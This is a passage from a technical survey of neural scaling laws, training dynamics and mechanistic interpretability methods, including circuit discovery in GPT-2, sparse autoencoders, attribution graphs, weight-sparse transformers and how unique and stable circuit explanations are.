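Theorists can derive a power law for kernel regression, which learns eigenfunctions in order from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. If the part of the target it has yet to learn shrinks as a power law, so does the loss. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney et al., 2022) solves a related model with random features. In this model, a power law in the data's spectrum produces a power law in the loss, and the loss levels off where the spectrum's power law ends. This explanation may not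 apply to language models, because they learn their features.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start instead from how far back in a text a model can find useful information. In their data, the correlation between two tokens n positions apart weakens roughly as n^(−β). A training set of P tokens only determines this correlation up to a random error of about P^(−1/2). Beyond some distance n*, the correlation is therefore indistinguishable from noise. Setting n*^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives

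n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Longer contexts make the next token easier to predict. With n tokens of context, the best possible loss exceeds its long-context limit by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within distance n*, its excess loss falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

| Dataset | β, from counts of token pairs | γ, from losses of trained models | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) |
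|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (stories written by language models) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable distance therefore takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by about 20 per cent.

To test the prediction, Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on datasets of increasing size and fitted an exponent to the lowest losses. On TinyStories, the 95 per cent interval for this exponent overlapped the predicted range when they fitted up to the first 10 of 12 points. On WikiText, the interval overlapped the predicted range when they fitted all 8 points. Overlap is a lenient test, particularly for WikiText, where the predicted range runs from 0.116 to 0.166. The formula did better on a more detailed test, in which they plotted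 the loss separately for each context length and rescaled the curves using β and γ. The rescaled curves fell nearly on top of one another.

They describe the prediction as having no free parameters, and they did not adjust anything to match the slope of the loss against dataset size. But they estimated γ from the losses of the model trained on the most data, because there are far too many possible contexts to count. Forecasting the exponent for a new text would therefore require first training a good model on it. Several architectures gave similar values of γ, which is evidence that it is a property of the text and not of the model.

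The WikiText correlations also follow one power law at short distances and another at long distances. Cagnetta and colleagues used the short-distance law, which applies up to about 32 tokens, because n* stayed within that range for their datasets. Nobody knows whether the same formula holds for industrial models, which train on trillions of tokens and can have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

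Loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. Barkeshli and colleagues built a graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 random links, and generated sequences by hopping from each node to a random neighbour. In these sequences, the frequencies of nodes and hops follow no power law, and correlations decay exponentially with distance. Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next node, and their reducible loss fell on average as N^(−1.03) and D^(−0.75). A power law fit the dependence on data with about 1/24 the squared error of the best exponential curve.

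Barkeshli and colleagues measured these exponents and didn't predict them. The only one they derived is for a method that simply counts how often each hop occurs, whose excess loss falls as 1/D, faster than the transformers managed. They then moved from simple sequences towards real English:

| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each token drawn from English word-pair statistics | 0.98 | 0.55 |
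| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Most of the change in the parameter exponent comes with the first step away from word pairs.

The mechanism of Cagnetta and colleagues can't produce the power law for random hops, because the next node depends only on the current one, so a longer context adds no useful information. Their explanation could still be right for English, but a straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for it, or for rival explanations based on discrete skills or superposition. Some of the regularity may also come from the training method. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that small models often fail to learn things they could represent, so the power law in N might disappear if each model size were trained with the best possible optimiser.

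### Why curvature settles near 2/η

A more complete derivation exists for a law about the curvature of the loss. For a single parameter near a minimum, the loss is approximately L(x) = ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so a gradient step with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The error shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1. For positive λ, this requires λ to be below 2/η, which is 20 when η = 0.1. At λ = 19, each step multiplies the error by −0.9, so the parameter overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. At λ = 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the error is more than 100 times as large.

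A network's sharpness is the greatest curvature of its loss in any direction of parameter space. It equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Under the quadratic formula, training at learning rate η should fail as soon as the sharpness passes 2/η. Simon and colleagues describe experiments from 2021 in which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR10 at several learning rates, using the full training set at every step. The sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value, but training did not fail. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability. If the pattern holds, halving the learning rate should double the value at which the sharpness levels off.

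Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why training doesn't diverge. The loss of a real network isn't quadratic, so its curvature changes from place to place. If x is the displacement along the sharpest direction and y stands for all the other parameters, the loss contains a term ½λ(y)x². The gradient of this term with respect to y is

½x² ∇λ(y)

Gradient descent moves y towards lower curvature, and this push grows with the square of the oscillation in x. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the oscillation grows until the push brings the sharpness back down. The oscillation then dies away, the sharpness starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats. This effect depends on how the curvature λ changes with y, which is a third derivative of the loss, so the quadratic formula does not capture it.

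Cohen and colleagues later turned this mechanism into a way to calculate the path of training, in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). They averaged over the oscillations and followed the smooth motion that remained. When only one direction is unstable, the averaged parameters θ obey, up to the choice of time unit,

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − ½σ² ∇S(θ)

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The value of σ² doesn't need fitting, because it has to be exactly large enough to hold S at 2/η. Setting dS/dt to zero gives σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/|∇S|².

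The calculated paths closely match those of real networks over long stretches of training, though this is practical to check only for small networks on small datasets. The calculated paths become less accurate at large learning rates, tend to be less accurate for cross-entropy loss than for squared error, and may not work well for networks with ReLU neurons. The results also cover only training that uses the full dataset at every step.

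The theory better explains why sharpness stops rising than why it rises. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but according to Simon and colleagues, there is still no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks.

### Neural collapse and heavy-tailed weights

Other laws concern the representations and weights of a trained network. In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues found a pattern in image classifiers at the end of training, which they named neural collapse. In the last hidden layer, the activations for all training examples of a class cluster tightly around their average. The class averages are also equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron when there are four classes.

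The angles follow from this symmetry. When the C class averages are measured from their common centre and scaled to length 1, they sum to zero. If every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of the sum is C + C(C − 1)c. Setting this to zero gives c = −1/(C − 1). For the ten classes of CIFAR10, any two averages should therefore be about 96 degrees apart.

Simon and colleagues cite later theoretical work that explains the arrangement as the one that minimises the sum of cross-entropy loss and a small penalty on the weights. As they summarise it, the argument doesn't require the labels to make sense, so it should also apply to flexible networks that have fitted random labels, like those of Zhang and colleagues, which can't generalise. If so, collapse on the training set is a sign of thorough fitting and can't by itself explain success on new data. A related pattern, more informative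 about the role of each layer, is that classes become better separated from one layer to the next, often at a regular rate.

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney looked for signs of good performance in a network's weights. Multiplying a weight matrix by its own transpose gives a square matrix whose eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer amplifies inputs in different directions. If a large square weight matrix has independent random entries, essentially none of these eigenvalues exceeds 4 times their average. Trained matrices often have a heavy tail of much larger eigenvalues, whose frequency falls off roughly as a power law. Simon and colleagues report that statistics of these eigenvalues correlate with model performance.

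That makes heavy tails a better candidate than neural collapse for tracking generalisation, but a correlation across trained models doesn't show that they cause it. Longer training or better data could produce both heavier tails and lower test error. Changing the tail while holding the data and training loss fixed would be more informative.

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that, after training, the first layer's weights, in the combination W₁ᵀW₁, line up with the average outer product of the output's gradient with respect to the input. This means the first layer amplifies the input directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. This relationship is inexact and theorists have only partly explained it, but it often predicts the most strongly amplified directions well.

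### Loss, abilities and mechanisms

Knowing the loss of a future model isn't enough to know what it will be able to do. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher on 19 collections of text, including scientific papers, computer code and mathematics problems, and Chinchilla had the lower loss on every one. But it scored lower than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams.

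| Exam | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Econometrics | 38.6% | 43.0% |
| Formal logic | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| Moral scenarios | 36.5% | 40.2% |

Some of these exams have only about a hundred questions, and guessing would score 25 per cent, so chance may account for part of the difference. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, and lower loss clearly goes with higher scores overall. But the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are unrelated to econometrics.

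Scaling laws also don't identify a network's mechanism, partly because they apply to networks of very different shapes. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's loss hardly depends on its shape when the number of parameters is fixed. One 6-layer network came within 3 per cent of the loss of a 48-layer one. This insensitivity to shape makes scaling laws useful, because engineers can forecast the loss without first choosing the depth. But the 48-layer network can carry out 48 successive attention steps and the 6-layer network only 6, so they can't use the same procedure when more than 6 steps are needed. Researchers have to examine a network's parts to find out which procedure it uses.

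## Finding a circuit and testing it

To find out which procedure a network uses, researchers choose a behaviour and a number that measures it, and decide what counts as a part of the network. They then alter parts while the network runs, work out what each important part does, and test whether the proposed circuit behaves like the whole network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) follows these steps for a grammatical task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

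### Choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. One of the sentences is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

They measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. Logits are the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of sentences, but gave it an average probability of only 49 per cent, since other words could also come next. The logit difference therefore measures only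 the choice between the two names and does not capture how the network comes to predict a name rather than another word. Results on this task depend heavily on prompts and scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same network got 79.7 per cent of a different set of prompts right.

The parts were whole attention heads, treated separately at each position in the sentence. The simplest way to test a part is ablation, which removes its activation. Setting the activation to zero can do more damage than intended, because later parts may depend on its usual value. Wang and colleagues instead replaced it with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. The average preserves the fact that a name occurs at this position, but not which name it is or that one name is repeated.

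Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on another input. Wang and colleagues developed a narrower version, path patching, which changes only what one head sends to certain later parts of the network. This separates the head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Three heads directly raised the score of the right name. They attended mostly to "Mary" and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that controlled where these three attended, and repeated the search back to the start of the sentence. The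 resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Role in the sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Produce a similar signal using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
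| Name mover heads (3) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

The signal about the repeated name mainly carried the name's position. When Wang and colleagues patched in a signal with a different position, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

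### Necessary parts and sufficient sets

A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. A set of parts is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the set is ablated. If a network contains two copies of a circuit and either can produce the answer, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. Someone who ablates one part at a time will find nothing important, and someone looking for a sufficient set may stop after finding one copy. A part can also be necessary but not sufficient. GPT-2 small fails at the name task without its first layer of ordinary neurons, but that layer can't move a name from one position to another.

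When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

They scored the finished circuit on three criteria. One of these, faithfulness, compares the circuit with the full network. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the original.

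Completeness requires the circuit C and the full model M to stay similar when the same heads K are removed from both. If F is the average logit difference, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. It was small for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when Wang and colleagues added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. The circuit therefore leaves out something important, and it's hard to say what, because these sets mixed heads from several classes.

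Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect the circuit's performance, at least after some of the other heads are removed. Every head passed, but the weakest accounted for only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was a worse explanation than the 26-head circuit but scored better on faithfulness. It came within 0.1 of the full network's score, while the 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short. Ablating whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, which its faithfulness score didn't show. Faithfulness also can't rule out a different circuit that scores just as well.

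Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the network identifies the wrong name because it is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the milk away, and the network then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

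A larger gap is that the circuit doesn't explain what the ordinary neurons contribute. Ablating any one layer of them, except the first, does little harm, but ablating all the layers after the first together destroys the ability.

### Why single neurons are poor units

An attention head is a large component that may do unrelated things on other kinds of text. Neurons are smaller, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. For example, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both cat faces and cars.

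Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a tiny network. It receives a list x of feature values, compresses them into a shorter list h and tries to reconstruct the original. In the form given in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), it computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. Some features are more important than others, so errors on them cost more. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and only two dimensions to store them in:

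- When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest.
- When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions.
- When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1 and only one feature is active, with value 1, the network also computes cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for each neighbouring feature and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, and a slightly negative b can remove the 0.31. This b also makes the active feature's output too low, but longer directions can correct that.

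Superposition works badly when several features are active at once. With five independent features, two or more coincide in 8 per cent of cases if each is active 10 per cent of the time, and in 81 per cent if each is active half the time. When features are rare, superposition therefore causes little interference, and neither of the two hidden dimensions corresponds to a single feature. Larger spaces can hold many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

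Elhage and colleagues considered it "very unclear" how far these results generalise to real networks. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. They lean towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

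### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a trained network stores rare features as overlapping directions, it may be possible to recover those directions from its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. In its basic form, it turns an activation vector a into a much longer list f and then reconstructs a from it:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b) and â = W_dec f

Training penalises the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖² and also penalises activity in f, so that only a few entries of f are active at once. Each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers had extracted features this way from models with billions of parameters.

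An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network but not how the neurons produced them. A transcoder has the same sparse design, but it learns to predict a neuron layer's output from that layer's input. Its features can therefore replace the neurons, and researchers can trace how one feature affects another.

The resulting features aren't always the ones researchers want. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that a language model completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. A general feature can also be inactive on cases that more specific features cover. For example, a feature for US cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles.

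### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used transcoders to build a replacement model, a version of a language model in which sparse features replace the neurons. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of neuron layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W(k→ℓ) a(k)

where a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k. A single feature can then cover a computation that the original network spreads over several layers, which makes the circuits shorter.

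The replacement only approximates the original model. The largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original half the time, on prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, a replacement with 30 million features had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

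To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error terms that supply whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. An error term appears in the graph as a node that influences later features but has no inputs or interpretation.

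With attention fixed, the direct effects between features are linear. The strength of an edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the weight connecting them, and the strengths of the edges into t add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of edges, so a program removes the least influential nodes. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Researchers then group related features by hand.

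*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside them.

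Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named a different state capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer, so this is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

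They estimate informally that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful examples they published capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. In one failure, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options. They could trace the answer back to a feature marking the right option, but not to how the model recognised 1945 as right, because that step depends on attention, which the method takes as given. For a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms.

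Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to features in the original model and the replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable as a source of hypotheses than as a finished circuit.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces these graphs for openly available models. Later that year, Kamath and colleagues extended the method to attention by scoring which features at two positions make a head attend from one to the other. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), this usually doesn't produce simple attention circuits either, because a computation can be spread across several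 heads, as it can across neurons.

### Training a network to have simpler circuits

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoided the replacement model by training networks whose parts are easier to interpret. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

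The networks learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a set level when everything else was held at its average activation. The circuits' parts were individual neurons and channels (single numbers that a layer reads or writes), and their edges were individual nonzero weights. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense networks, which have few zero weights, of similar overall loss. They were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, since ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

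The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative activation for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to determine whether a list in the code is nested inside another and so needs two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with only one bracket. Both the full network and dense networks of similar ability made this error. This result is more informative than a high faithfulness score because it comes from inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

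Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. At a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the network worse at predicting code. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense ones of comparable ability. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves performance and makes the circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train leading models this way.

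They also tried to explain a dense network using a sparse one. They trained the sparse network alongside "bridges" that translate between the two networks' activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to output the other type. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect.

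### Sparse networks in 2026

Setting weights to zero after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), removing weights from a trained image classifier made its circuits slightly larger at the same level of faithfulness. In the main comparison, the share of all nodes that belonged to the circuit rose by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. But these networks kept at least a tenth of their weights, far more than Gao and colleagues' sparsest networks, so the timing of the zeroing may not be the only reason for the difference.

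*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes larger transformers that were trained as sparse networks from the start. They have about 416 million weights, up to 90 per cent of them zero, and learned to choose steps in computer-checked proofs. Even the sparsest has about 42 million nonzero weights.

Much smaller circuits can be enough for individual prompts. For 16 children's-story prompts in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a median of 12 neurons was enough to reach 95 per cent faithfulness. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits reached that level, but ablating the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold in only 11. Each circuit covers a single prompt on which the model was at least 80 per cent confident, so the result is narrower than one for a whole task.

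Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ablated single weights in the neuron layers without first choosing a task. They recorded where the predictions changed in ordinary text and had a language model write a rule for when each weight matters. One weight in a story-writing model, for example, matters around words such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovers at most 25 per cent. To pass, the rule must also apply to no more than half of the text.

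| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that reliably held on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. A rule of this kind describes when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. Even in the best of the four models, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed.

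## How unique, stable and complete circuit explanations are

The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found preserves most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. But the network has 144 heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets, too many to check. If many other sets would pass the same tests, the tests don't establish that this circuit is the explanation.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

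In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and accept either.

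They first ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation on the neurons before it. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a candidate group of neurons, they replaced its activations with those from another input. The network's output had to change exactly as the algorithm's would under the same swap. They tried two algorithms by hand, and both passed, fitting the network in a total of 159 ways.

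As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations.

These counts probably overstate the problem for larger tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, aside from a little added noise, so a circuit has few cases to reproduce. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. They did find 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, but those layers were again only three neurons wide.

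*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that one task in a large network can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. A large network has so many possible circuits that some very different sets of connections must add up to nearly the same output. If the network's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference in output doesn't change the answer. The proof doesn't show how often researchers will find such circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives some evidence on this from three families of pretrained language models. It tests every subset of a group of neurons that an ordinary analysis would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

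### When two descriptions amount to the same explanation

One reply is that different descriptions can be compatible. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which refer to different quantities but make the same predictions. They also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That may satisfy an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but anyone who accepts this standard gives up the claim to know which procedure the network follows.

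Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so Sun and Toneva create variants of a network by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the procedure it uses. They count two networks as similar if a linear transformation turns the hidden activations of one into those of the other. A pair of networks scores 1 if the first is no more similar to its own variants than to the second, and 0 if it is always more similar to its own variants.

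They tested the score on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures they built sort the list and two count duplicates, with 100 implementations of each procedure. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method separates broad strategies as well as exact procedures.

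On the name task, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 on average with each other and Pythia models 0.92, but the two families scored only 0.13 with each other. So not every pair of networks counts as equivalent. But to create variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva need to know which parts lie outside its circuit, so a mistake in identifying the circuit also affects the score. Their score also compares whole networks, so it doesn't show which of the 45,500 readings of the XOR network are equivalent.

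Two other papers report conflicting results on how often different circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the inputs while keeping the task fixed led to structurally different circuits that computed the same thing, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher who finds two circuits therefore has to test whether they behave alike before treating them as versions of one mechanism.

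The reply also depends on what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction addresses this by comparing interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. *Parasite Features* (2026) sets out the strict form, which requires a set of neurons for which swapping activations always has the same effect as swapping a variable in the algorithm. Looser forms first apply a reversible function φ to the activations, so that a variable can be spread over many neurons.

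If φ can be any such function, the test becomes too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm then matches any network perfectly. In experiments that included the name task, even networks with random weights passed the swapping test almost perfectly. Such a match reflects the choice of φ and provides very little evidence about the network.

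The usual remedy is to allow only linear functions, which fits the assumption that features are directions in activation space. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model is known to represent such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can. The restriction is therefore reasonable for language models but may miss real mechanisms in other networks. The proof is a serious problem for methods that search for a flexible φ. It doesn't affect circuits such as that of Wang and colleagues, whose parts are whole attention heads, though other circuits can still explain the same behaviour.

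### How much circuits change with the prompts and the method

A circuit can also vary simply because researchers measure it imprecisely. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. The importance of a connection e on a prompt x is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e taken from x′) − Y(x)

where Y is the measure of performance and x′ is an altered version of the prompt. A program averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the most important connections. With different prompts the averages shift, and connections near the cut-off enter or leave the circuit.

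In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. Exact scores are slow to compute, so many researchers use a fast gradient-based approximation called edge attribution patching. With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on altered sets of prompts, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were the name task, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

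| Change to the prompts | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and network disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing at random from the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 per cent of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn samples.

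Changing the program's settings could have a larger effect. On the year task, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the instruction-tuned version of Llama. The circuits shared only three connections, yet they disagreed with the full network on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts respectively. The evidence from the name task is weaker because the circuits there, which had at most 12 connections, weren't good explanations of the same Llama model. They disagreed with it on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

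Conclusions about a circuit also depend on the type of ablation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with ones from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Miller and colleagues, cited in *Explanation Multiplicity*, concluded that faithfulness scores reflect a researcher's choices as well as the circuit. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because setting an activation to zero tests what happens without the part's usual output, while using an activation from another prompt tests what happens when the part carries the wrong information. A researcher who reports that a part is important should therefore say under which intervention.

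Noise from the gradient approximation affects only the methods that use it. Wang and colleagues, for example, avoided it by patching heads directly. The other sources of variation are harder to avoid, because any method that averages scores over prompts and then applies a cut-off can turn small fluctuations into different circuits. The best reply to this evidence of instability is that the overlap measure counts every connection equally, so a circuit could score badly even if its main connections stayed the same and only minor ones changed. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that instability doesn't prove that there are several correct circuits, since better estimates might reduce it.

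### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A separate question is whether the features of sparse autoencoders come from what the network has learned. Researchers often judge these features by an automated interpretability score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a version in which a language model describes a feature from examples, then predicts which new texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions.

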